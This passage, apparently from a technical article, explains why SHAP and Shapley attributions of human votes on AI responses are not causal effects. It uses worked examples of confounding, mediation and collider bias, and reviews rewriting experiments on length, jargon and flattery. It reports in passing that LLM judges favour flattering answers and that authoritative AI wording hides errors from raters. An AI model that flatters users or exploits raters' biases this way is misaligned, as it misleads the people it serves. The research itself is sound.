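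Prolific concludes that people mostly agree about which response is better and differ mainly in how they decide. The HUMAINE data can't be used to test that agreement directly, because participants hold their own conversations and no two people vote on the same pair of responses. Adding information about the voter didn't improve predictions, but this is also weak evidence of agreement, because the data contains about two decisive votes per person, far too few to estimate each person's weights for a dozen attributes.

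A better test would have several people vote on the same pairs and some of them vote again later. If two voters agreed with each other as often as a voter agreed with their own earlier vote, a single set of weights would be enough. If two voters agreed much less often than that, the analyst should fit separate predictors for different voters before ranking any attributes.

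## Why an attribution weight is not a causal effect

Suppose a SHAP chart of a preference predictor shows that more bold text pushes predictions towards a win. The chart can support the conclusion that the predictor relies on bold text, but it doesn't establish that adding bold text to an answer would win it more votes. That is a claim about how people vote, and whether the data support it depends on why some answers have bold text and others don't.

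An analyst can easily check the first conclusion by entering a higher count of bold phrases and seeing whether the predictor's output rises. Janzing and colleagues have this kind of change in mind when they defend the marginal version. The only causal fact the analyst needs to know is that the inputs determine the output. The analyst doesn't need to know whether length affects completeness, or even whether the vote affects some of the measurements.

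The second conclusion requires the change in the predictor's output to match the change in real votes when someone edits the response. The two changes can differ if something missing from the predictor affects both the attribute and the vote, if the predictor holds fixed an attribute that the edit would change, or if one of the inputs is itself a result of the voter's preference. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns practitioners against unjustified causal interpretations.

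### Bold text that has no effect

Suppose a strong model and a weak model answer the same 1,000 prompts. The strong model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, independently of each other. The strong model wins 70% of the time regardless of formatting, so bold text has no effect on the votes.

| Which answer has bold text | Comparisons | Wins for the strong model | Wins for the only answer with bold text |
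|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model's | 640 | 448 | 448 |
| Only the weak model's | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Both | 160 | 112 | – |
| Neither | 160 | 112 | – |

In the 680 comparisons where only one answer has bold text, that answer wins 460 times, or 67.6%. It wins so often because the strong model wrote it in 640 of those comparisons. Model identity is a confounder because it affects both the formatting and the vote.

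A logistic regression whose only input is bold text gives it a coefficient of log(460/220) = 0.74, so SHAP assigns bold text 0.74 in log-odds whenever only one answer has it. This value describes the predictor correctly, and collecting a million votes would not change it. But if the weak model's developer added bold text to every answer, the model's predicted win rate would rise from 39% to 54%, while its actual win rate would stay at 30%.

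Comparing answers within a fixed pair of models removes the association between bold text and winning. The strong model wins 70% of the time in every row of the table, so once we know which model wrote which answer, formatting doesn't help predict which answer wins. A regression that includes model identity gives model identity a coefficient of 0.85 and bold text a coefficient of zero, so the marginal SHAP value of bold text is also zero.

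The conditional version brings the association back, which partly undoes an analyst's control for model identity. If only answer A has bold text, there is a 94% chance that the strong model wrote it, so knowing the formatting changes the expected prediction even though the predictor does not use formatting. When the strong model did write A, the conditional version gives bold text 0.37 of the 0.85 in log-odds, or 44% of the credit.

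Some of this confounding appears in real votes. Adding terms for the AI models more than halved the associations of votes with bold text in the French arena data and with sycophancy in HUMAINE.

### Differences between one model's answers

Even after controlling for the model, the remaining association may not be the effect of bold text, because answers by the same model also differ in other ways. Suppose again that bold text has no effect, and that two equally strong models each write a thorough answer half the time. Both use bold text in 70% of their thorough answers and 30% of the others. A thorough answer beats a less thorough one 80% of the time, and all other comparisons are even. Answers with bold text will still win more often than answers without it, because more of them are thorough.

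When only one answer has bold text, there is a 49% chance that it is thorough and the other isn't, and a 9% chance of the reverse. In the remaining 42%, the answers are equally thorough. The answer with bold text therefore wins 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 62% of the time. Both models have the same strength and habits, so adding a term for each model changes nothing. Only a good measurement of thoroughness would remove the association between bold text and winning.

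The type of request can also bias an attribute's weight, even though both answers respond to the same prompt. Model X might be better than Y at tutorials and also use more bold text there, while the two models are alike on everything else. A single strength per model averages over both kinds of request, so bold text would still get credit for X's skill at tutorials. Estimating a separate strength for each model on each type of request would solve this problem.

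SHAP's documentation contains *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so the true effects were known. They then fitted a tree-based predictor to eight features and compared its SHAP values with those effects.

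| Feature | True effect on renewal | What SHAP showed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | None (encountering bugs has a negative effect) | Positive |
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative |
| Advertising spending | None | Positive |
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive, close to the true effect |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report more of them and renew more often. The sales force also offers them smaller discounts. The predictor had no measure of this need, so bug reports and discounts served as proxies for it. This made the forecasts better, but introducing more bugs would not lead more customers to renew.

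Advertising was easier to correct because the data included its causes, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which works in three steps. For votes, an analyst interested in bold text would:

1. Predict the difference in bold text from its possible confounders.
2. Predict the vote from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of the bold difference that the first model missed is related to the part of the vote that the second model missed.

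The method correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). It still gave a large negative estimate for discounts, because no model can adjust for an unmeasured need. Style control has the same limitation. If the three steps use ordinary linear regressions, they give bold text exactly the same coefficient as a single regression that includes all the confounders, so a more flexible method mainly helps when the confounders have nonlinear effects.

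### When one attribute works through another

Including another attribute sometimes hides a real effect. Suppose every extra hundred words adds half a point of completeness on average, each point of completeness adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, and length has no other effect. Completeness is then a mediator, because the effect of length passes through it.

If the predictor includes only length, its coefficient is about 0.4 per hundred words, and a response that is 200 words longer gets a SHAP value of about 0.8 for length. If the predictor also includes completeness, the coefficient and marginal SHAP value for length are both zero. The zero coefficient is correct for padding, which adds words but no content, while 0.4 is correct for longer answers in which the extra words add as much content as they usually do in this data. A developer who instructs a model to write more could get either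 result, depending on what the model adds.

In a similar case from the simulated subscription data, sales calls raised renewal both directly and by leading to more interactions with the customer. The predictor had both features and shifted most of the effect of calls onto interactions, so SHAP understated the total effect of calls. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a predictor to sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

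To find the full effect of an attribute, an analyst should therefore include its causes and leave out its consequences. This is hard to apply to responses because completeness could be a cause or a consequence of length. If how much a response covers determines its length, completeness is a common cause of length and the vote, and leaving it out would credit length with an effect it doesn't have. The votes, the scores and the two coefficients could be exactly the same if length instead determined completeness.

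Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for a feature is usually safer when its role is unclear. Controlling for a consequence hides or splits up a real effect, while leaving out a confounder can make an effect appear where none exists. This advice works for completeness but can fail for an input that the outcome influences.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this failure with a blood test for diabetes. The patients ate breakfast before the test, against their doctor's instructions. Their glucose reading $G$ is

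$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The amount of carbohydrate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of the patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose. A variable with two causes like this is called a collider.

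Once a doctor knows a patient's glucose reading, information about the patient's breakfast becomes useful. The table shows what the equation implies for three patients who all have a reading of 130.

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 40 | 87% |
| 60 | 21% |
| 80 | 1% |

Collider bias is the association that appears between two causes when an analyst holds their common effect fixed. For example, if a patient has a high blood sugar reading, a large breakfast accounts for it and gives the doctor less reason to suspect diabetes, whereas after a small breakfast, diabetes is the likely explanation.

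Martin and Haufe computed ordinary Shapley values for this data, using the best possible prediction from each set of known variables. Large breakfasts received negative values, which would suggest that they protect against diabetes. For the patient who ate 80, the prediction falls from the average of 15% to 1%. Breakfast accounts for −8.3 percentage points of this change and glucose for −5.6. These values are a sensible description of the prediction, since a good predictor should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, but they don't measure how breakfast affects the patient.

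The bias can also make a real effect appear reversed. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values were mostly negative. Body mass index and diabetes both raise blood sugar, and the predictor also used two measures of blood sugar.

### Ratings that depend on the preference

An attribute in a vote study can play the part of glucose if the voter is the one who rates it. Suppose voters choose a response and then rate how trustworthy each one is. A response with more citations gets a higher rating, but so does the response they prefer, because of the halo effect. The difference in trust ratings is then

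$$T = c + M + u$$

where $c$ is the difference in citations, $M$ is how strongly the voter prefers A, and $u$ is noise. Let all three be independent with a variance of 1, so citations have no effect on the preference. A linear regression of the preference on both attributes gives

$$\hat M = 0.5\,T - 0.5\,c$$

The coefficient for citations is negative because citations account for part of a high trust rating, just as breakfast accounted for part of a high glucose reading. If the variables are normally distributed, citations receive 37% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. An analyst would report that citations are fairly important and that voters dislike them, although voters don't care about them.

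Testing the predictor on new votes would not reveal the mistake, because adding citations raises the share of variation that the regression accounts for from 33% to 50%, and this improvement would hold in new data from the same voters. If the analyst leaves out the trust rating, the coefficient for citations is correctly zero.

If trust does influence votes, an analysis that drops it will miss that influence. A better solution is to get the ratings from people who haven't seen the vote and have no stake in it. The voter's opinion of the answer doesn't affect software counts of words, headings or citations, but it can affect an LLM judge's scores if the transcript includes the voter's reaction.

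### Shapley values with a causal order

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into Shapley values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that the marginal version covers only direct effects. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals using the temperature but not the season. For a 13-degree day, the marginal version gives the same explanation in autumn and winter, although 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter.

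They propose a different worth for a set of attributes $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

Judea Pearl's symbol *do* means setting the attributes to these values instead of just observing them. If length affects completeness, setting the length also changes the completeness that goes into the predictor. Janzing and colleagues apply *do* to the predictor's inputs, while Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real attributes. They can also split each Shapley value into a direct effect and an indirect one that passes through other attributes.

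*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Frye, Rowat and Feige, still fills in unknown attributes conditionally, but averages only over orders of arrival in which known causes come before their effects. A cause therefore gets credit for everything that follows from it.

The earlier example of a predictor that uses only completeness shows how much the causal assumptions matter. Completeness and length have a correlation of 0.8, and response A is one standard deviation higher on both. The predictor's output is 1, and the table shows how much of it each method credits to length, using the formulas that Heskes and colleagues derive for two attributes.

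| Why length and completeness are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length affects completeness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Completeness affects length | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else affects both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All four rows fit the same data and the same predictor. The marginal version gives the same answer in every row, and so does the conditional version, because neither uses causal information. The asymmetric version credits length when a third factor is responsible for the correlation, which Heskes and colleagues consider a mistake. They also show that its values can change with an assumption that makes no difference to the data. Suppose a predictor returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When it returns 1, each input has a value of 1/4. If an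 analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, without claiming that the first influences the second, the values become 0 and 1/2.

Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that people often give the most credit to whatever started a chain of events, which supports using the asymmetric version of Shapley values. This version also works when only part of the order is known, for example that one attribute comes before another.

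Neither method corrects for a confounder that is missing from the predictor. In the bold-text example, the regression without model identity does use bold text, so both methods give it credit. Martin and Haufe likewise found that large breakfasts had negative causal Shapley values. These methods estimate how changing one real attribute would affect the predictor's output. That equals the effect on votes only if the change would affect the predictor's output in the same way as voters' choices.

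### Credit for links, and cc-Shapley

*Shapley Flow* (2020), by Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, gives credit to the arrows in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In one prediction of a person's income, age looked unimportant under three other Shapley methods because its effects along different arrows had opposite signs. Response length could likewise get a value near zero if longer answers win votes by being more complete and lose them by being tedious. Separate values for the arrows would show both effects, but the analyst has to draw all the arrows first.

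Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", to remove collider bias. To measure the importance of an attribute $X_j$, they average this difference over the usual sets $S$ of other attributes:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The method observes the attribute of interest but sets the others. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130, the reading is no longer evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of zero. Glucose still gets −5.6 points for the patient who ate 80, so the two values don't add up to the fall of almost 14 points in the prediction. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of efficiency, the axiom that the values sum to the total, because treating all attributes alike allowed the bias.

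However, a cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing an attribute. Glucose gets credit even though it doesn't cause diabetes in this example. The method also removes collider bias but can leave confounding. In the bold-text example, with model identity included and the correct causal graph, bold text would still get +8.8 percentage points whenever only answer A has it. This is half of the raw 17.6-point advantage, because one of the two orders considers bold text before model identity.

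A related method, do-Shapley by Jung and colleagues, sets the attribute of interest as well. It would give bold text a weight of zero. Martin and Haufe criticise it because it gives both glucose and breakfast zero, which makes it useless for diagnosis. This problem matters less for votes, because the text exists before anyone votes on it, so its attributes can be causes of the vote but not effects. Of all these methods, do-Shapley comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to know.

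### What anyone knows about response attributes

| Method | Causal knowledge it needs | Available for response attributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | The inputs determine the predictor's output | Yes |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | At least a partial order of causes and effects | In part |
| Causal Shapley values | An order, and the reason for any correlation the order doesn't explain | In part |
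| *Shapley Flow* | The full causal graph | No |
| cc-Shapley | The full graph including the vote, with no hidden common causes | No |

Some of the order is certain. The prompt and the choice of model come before the text, and the text comes before the vote. This is enough to handle the bold-text example, provided the predictor includes model identity. With the model placed first, both the asymmetric and causal versions give bold text zero.

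The causal order among the attributes is much less clear. A language model produces a response's length, completeness and headings together as it writes, and the analyst measures them afterwards. An editor could make the response more complete by adding a paragraph, replacing a weak paragraph with a better one, or compressing the whole answer to make room for more. Each of these edits would change length differently, so an arrow between completeness and length has no definite meaning until someone specifies the edit.

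Researchers can try to estimate a causal graph from the data. Bucur (2025), in a presentation on causal Shapley values, mentions a team that did this with the DirectLiNGAM algorithm and used the graph to compute the values. Martin and Haufe tested the same algorithm on 3,000 simulated systems. When the second variable was mainly a collider, including it often changed the first variable's coefficient a great deal. Setting the second variable instead left that coefficient almost unchanged, even though the algorithm had to estimate the graph. But those systems were linear and had no hidden common causes. In preference data, votes are yes-or-no outcomes, and thoroughness or quality can affect many attributes at once without appearing in the data.

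Chen and colleagues prefer the marginal and conditional versions because the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out causal information only replaces explicit assumptions with hidden ones, and he welcomes attempts to include it even as an assumption. Both points apply to votes. An analyst who isn't sure of the graph can compute the values under several plausible ones and report the range. In the example with length and completeness, the credit for length would run from 0 to 0.8, so readers would see that the data can't determine it.

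### Using attributions to form hypotheses

Dillon and colleagues advise against using SHAP to decide what to change, unless the features in the model vary because of an experiment. The regional economy in their simulation was an exception because it varied independently of everything else that mattered. Screen position is similar in an arena that assigns answers to the left and right at random. Its coefficient estimates a causal effect because neither the quality of an answer nor the model that wrote it influences where it appears. Bold text and length are not assigned at random in ordinary arena votes, so the same reasoning does not apply to the coefficients for those attributes.

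They still see uses for SHAP in causal work. Their bar plot groups features that carry overlapping information about the outcome. The plot showed that advertising overlapped with four features, including the two that an analyst needed to control for, usage and the last upgrade. A similar plot for votes might show that bold text overlaps with headings and completeness. The analyst would still have to decide which of these cause bold text and which result from it.

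Attribution studies can still help researchers with a limited budget choose which of dozens of attributes to test in rewriting experiments. A SHAP chart can be made from existing votes. If it gives bold text a large weight and an experiment then finds no effect, the researchers have wasted only one experiment.

A SHAP chart can also lead researchers to overlook attributes that matter, and experiments won't correct the mistake if nobody tests those attributes. Length may have a short bar because its effect was credited to completeness, or because its good and bad effects cancel out. Attributes that rarely vary also get short bars. Researchers who use a SHAP ranking to choose which attributes to test should therefore also check each attribute's simple association with winning and how often the two responses differ on it.

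## Experiments that change one attribute at a time

An experiment can show whether adding bold text wins votes, because the experimenter decides which answers have it. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Take a response and write a second version that differs on one attribute, such as bold text.
2. Check that this attribute changed and that others, such as correctness and length, did not.
3. Randomise which version each voter sees, or which side of the screen each version appears on.
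4. Compare how often the two versions win.

The versions answer the same prompts and come from the same AI models, so confounders such as model identity can't explain a difference in their win rates.

Voters can either choose between the two versions directly or compare one of them, assigned at random, with another model's answer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both designs estimate the same coefficient, but the direct comparison needs fewer votes. Suppose bold text raises a 50% chance of winning to 54.3%, as one standard deviation more of it did in one of the French regressions. Detecting this effect with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,060 decisive votes in a direct comparison, but about 4,240 against another model's answer. However, voters who see two nearly identical texts may notice a difference they would overlook in an arena. The comparison with another model's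 answer comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects people's judgements of accuracy. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, rather than rewriting existing responses. Crowdworkers then rated the outputs individually instead of voting between them. One group marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers also checked a sample of outputs for errors themselves. The table shows how many outputs the crowdworkers and the researchers each thought contained a factual error, leaving out refusals.

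| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found 11 times as many outputs with factual errors as the crowdworkers did with the authoritative instruction, but fewer than twice as many with the cautious one. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so their percentages have margins of error of roughly 10 points, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance.

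If an authoritative tone makes people miss errors when they score correctness, an attribution study that trains its predictor on those scores will attribute some of the effect of tone to correctness.

However, the hidden instructions changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. People also rated simply worded outputs as less assertive. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that the effect may run from quality to perceived assertiveness rather than the reverse.

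### Rewriting twice

Rewriting an existing response preserves more of it than generating a new one, but language models also make changes that nobody requested, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this problem by having the model rewrite every response twice. To test bold text on a response that has none, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it again. The experimenter then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so the corrections cancel out:

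$$\text{effect} = \text{average of } \bigl[R(\text{rewrite with the attribute}) - R(\text{rewrite without it})\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the score from a reward model. The method explains what reward models prefer, and no people voted in the study.

To test the method on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or vice versa, and rewrite it again to switch back. A reward model should penalise typos but not an opening vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6, then −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate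 grew as they added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also compared double rewriting with the simplest observational method, which takes the average score of responses with an attribute and subtracts the average score of responses without it. For several leading reward models, the observational method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness. Much of these models' apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

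Double rewriting depends on two assumptions:

- The unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.
- Their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds a summary whenever it adds headings and deletes the summary when it removes them. Both rewrites would then be equally polished, but only one would have a summary, so the estimated effect of headings would include the effect of the summary. *RewardExplainer* (2026), another study of reward models, gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Two LLM judges rated the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10, and one of them gave direct rewrites an average of 9.38 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. A procedure that guides the edits with evidence narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing.

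Even with perfect rewrites, adding and removing an attribute can have effects of different sizes. Models tend to use lists where they suit the content, so removing a list may hurt an answer more than adding one helps an answer that didn't need it. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately. A developer who wants to remove lists needs the estimate for answers that already have them.

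### Five attributes tested on people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare the choices of people, reward models and LLM judges. GPT-4o created 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The questions about length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie. They were paid online participants, except that the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required specialist knowledge. The table shows how often the majority of people, and the reward models, preferred the version with more of the attribute.

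| Version with more | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure, such as lists | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People chose the flattering versions about half the time, while LLM judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time. An experimenter who used LLM judges in place of human voters would have wrongly concluded that flattery wins votes. Reward models would also have been misleading about jargon and length.

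The 33.7% for length is based on majority votes among three people, so it exaggerates how strongly individuals disliked the longer versions. According to the published agreement rate, all three agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority, compared with about 22 if they had tossed coins. The longer version received between 39% and 50% of the individual votes, depending on which pairs were unanimous and assuming that dissenters voted for the other version and not for a tie.

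GPT-4o was told to lengthen each answer and change nothing else, but it couldn't do this without adding content or padding. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, it added details about jogging and cycling to a short sentence about exercise, but also phrases such as "muscular fortification". People disliked jargon when it was tested separately, so jargon may explain some of the apparent effect of length.

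The result for structure also needs checking, because the appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the supposedly unstructured versions may have kept their lists.

### Observed associations and experimental effects

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the same attributes in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. The table shows the observed associations next to the experimental results. It includes the range of individual votes implied by the agreement rates to make the two more comparable.

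| Attribute | Chosen in existing data when only one response had it | Share of individual votes in the experiment | Share of majorities in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 70% to 77% | About 90% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 30% to 44% | 20.9% |

The existing data and the experiment agree fairly well on structure once we count individual votes, but they show opposite effects for jargon. In ordinary answers, technical terms may accompany expertise or detail, which people value, whereas the experiment added terms without adding expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may also notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two answers. The prompts also differed, which could explain part of the reversal.

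The results for length also differ across studies. In the French arena votes, longer answers won slightly more often, but in this experiment, the lengthened versions lost more often than they won. Both results could be correct if voters favor answers with more content but dislike padding.

These observational figures are simple associations, not SHAP values. None of the experimenters computed SHAP values for human votes on the same attributes, so it is unclear how well a SHAP ranking predicts experimental effects. Li and colleagues' SHAP study can't settle this because the attributes it covers include conciseness but not structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. To test this directly, researchers would fit a predictor to arena votes, choose some attributes with high SHAP values and some with low ones, rewrite answers to the same prompts to vary each one, and have the same kind of voters judge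 them.

### Recent experiments with people

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so existing votes could hardly separate quality from length. People picked the better output 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had the same AI model regenerate outputs to a requested number of words, so that the length difference was reversed, and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. They analysed the results with a simple model in which the reversal changes only the sign of the length component $L$ and leaves the remaining component $Q$ unchanged:

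$$\text{win rate before} = 50 + Q + L \qquad \text{win rate after} = 50 + Q - L$$

If the better output had won 67% of the time before the reversal and 55% after, $L$ would be 6 points and $Q$ would be 11. But *JudgmentBench* warns that this calculation doesn't isolate a bias towards length. Shortening a good answer can remove useful content, and $L$ includes the effect of losing it.

Testing only two lengths can also hide an effect. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of responses and asked people to judge whether each was correct, so it measured how well they detect errors rather than which answer they prefer. When a response was wrong, people had an estimated 25% chance of judging it incorrect if it was short, 54% if it was medium and 31% if it was long. If the study had compared only short and long responses, length would have seemed to matter little.

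Experimenters who change a response's tone need to check that its content stays the same. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested comments on personal conflicts that were rewritten to sound more receptive to the person asking for advice. A language model checked whether each rewrite kept the original conclusion. The 196 participants preferred the receptive versions of human comments by 1.00 point on the study's scale (interval 0.90 to 1.09).

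The researchers then regressed this preference on the difference in word count. The intercept, which is the preference expected when both versions have the same length, was 0.99, so the receptive versions didn't win by being longer. Among responses that found the asker at fault, the preference was much smaller for those from a language model (0.28) than for human comments (1.17). The language model's responses may already have been fairly receptive before anyone rewrote them.

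Some attributes are easier to isolate because they are separate from the answer's text. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare two ways of placing an advertisement in a response. They saw the same pairs with and without a label on the advertisement, in random order, so the study could estimate the label's effect without using a language model to rewrite anything. Overall preferences were very similar across random halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

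### Varying several attributes at once

A factorial experiment tests several attributes together by using every combination of their levels. With bold text, length and tone at two levels each, there are eight versions of every answer. Market researchers use a related method called conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products described by several attributes. The researchers often test only some of the combinations, chosen to keep the attributes as close to uncorrelated as possible.

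When the design makes the attributes independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree, and in a model without interactions, those attributes no longer share credit. For example, if half the long answers and half the short answers have bold text, bold text gets no credit for the effect of length. An attribute that the experimenter didn't vary can still share credit with a varied attribute if the two change together.

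Shapley values still have to divide any interaction between the attributes. Suppose different versions of an answer compete against the same opponent and win at these rates:

| Version | Without bold text | With bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 50% |
| Long | 52% | 62% |

Bold text adds 10 points to long answers and nothing to short ones. The average effect is 5 points in this experiment, where half the answers are long, but it would be 8 points for a developer whose answers are long 80% of the time. A report should therefore give the effect in each condition as well as the average. Existing votes could show the same interaction, but they may contain very few short answers with bold text.

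*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) applies the method to generated images. Participants made eight choices between pictures of care robots that varied in style, size, location and means of locomotion, with three levels for each attribute. There are 81 possible robots and 3,240 possible pairs, so each person saw only a small fraction. The design's *D*-efficiency, which measures how precisely it can estimate the effects, was 0.61. A perfectly balanced and uncorrelated design usually scores 1. Size and locomotion influenced choices the most.

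The same design could test AI responses, but an image generator or a rewriter may link attributes that the experimenter meant to vary independently. If large robots also look less friendly in the generated images, the estimated effect of size will include the effect of friendliness.

### A low Shapley share and a large effect

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* shows why the size of an attribute's Shapley value poorly predicts the effect of changing that attribute. The paper audits language models that play consumers, so its results don't show how people choose. In one task, Meta's Muse Glimmer gave a 43.8% probability to choosing Flight A (\$200, five hours) over Flight B (\$350, two hours).

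The audit divided the prompt into 49 pieces, mostly single words, and estimated each piece's Shapley value by starting with placeholders and restoring the pieces in random orders. The four attribute values received only 11.2% of the total credit, measured by absolute value. The table gives their effects in log-odds, with positive numbers favouring Flight A.

| Piece of the prompt | Shapley value | Effect when added alone | What the complete prompt loses without it |
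|---|---|---|---|
| \$200 (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| 5 hours (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| \$350 (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 hours (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |

Removing the \$200 from the complete prompt lowers the chance of choosing Flight A from 44% to 11%. Removing Flight B's two hours instead raises it to 89%.

The 11.2% is low partly because the credit is split among 49 pieces, not just these four. An equal split would give the four 8.2%. The largest Shapley value in magnitude, −1.30, was for the letter B at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B".

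The Shapley values are also small because a price means little without the words around it. Suppose \$200 adds 1.9 to the log-odds only if nine other pieces are present, including those that identify it as the price of Flight A. In a random order, the price comes last among these ten pieces one time in ten, so its Shapley value is 0.19. Removing it from the complete prompt still lowers the log-odds by the full 1.9. The real prompt is more complicated, but these numbers are close to the actual figures for \$200.

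Despite the low share, the models did take the flights into account. In ten other tasks, one flight was better on at least one of the two attributes and worse on neither, and all four models in the audit gave that flight a chance above 90% every time.

Removing a price is also different from changing it. When the audit raised Flight A's price from \$200 to \$350, the log-odds of choosing Flight A fell by 3.25, and the probability fell from 44% to 3%. A factorial experiment then tested every combination of this change and ten edits to the wording and formatting, using 2,048 prompts. With all ten edits in place, the price increase lowered the log-odds by only 2.50.

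Wording mattered even more for a weaker cue, the word "only" in front of \$200. In the original prompt, adding "only" raised the chance of choosing Flight A from 43.8% to 53.1%. Across all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, it raised the chance in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. A researcher who tested one wording could have reported an increase, a decrease or no effect. People may be less sensitive to formatting, but experimenters who test an attribute on a few prompts could also get a result that depends on the prompts they chose.

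### Attributes that cannot change alone

Experimenters can bold parts of an answer without changing its words, but making it more complete requires adding information, which also makes it longer unless something else is cut or condensed. Correcting an error also changes what the answer claims, and the new claim may be more surprising or less welcome to the voter. In these cases, an experiment measures the effect of a particular edit, so "adding two missing steps raised the win rate by 6 points" is a more accurate description of the result than "completeness is worth 6 points".

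Swapping one chatbot for another changes even more attributes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot without knowing how sycophantic its instructions were, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. If they asked for a different one, they got a different AI model as well as different instructions, so their choices can't isolate a preference for sycophancy.

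Results can also depend on how people encounter the attribute. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people who compared two written answers split evenly over flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants held conversations with the AI and rated an objective persona as less respectful than the ordinary version and two sycophantic ones. The studies don't contradict each other, because the second collected ratings of respect rather than votes, but a result from single answers may not apply to conversations. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to English questions with a single reply.

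An average effect can hide disagreement among voters, as can an attribution from pooled votes. Researchers can detect this disagreement only if each person judges several pairs that vary the same attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed at most three judgements per person, which limited each participant's influence but left too little data to estimate individual preferences.
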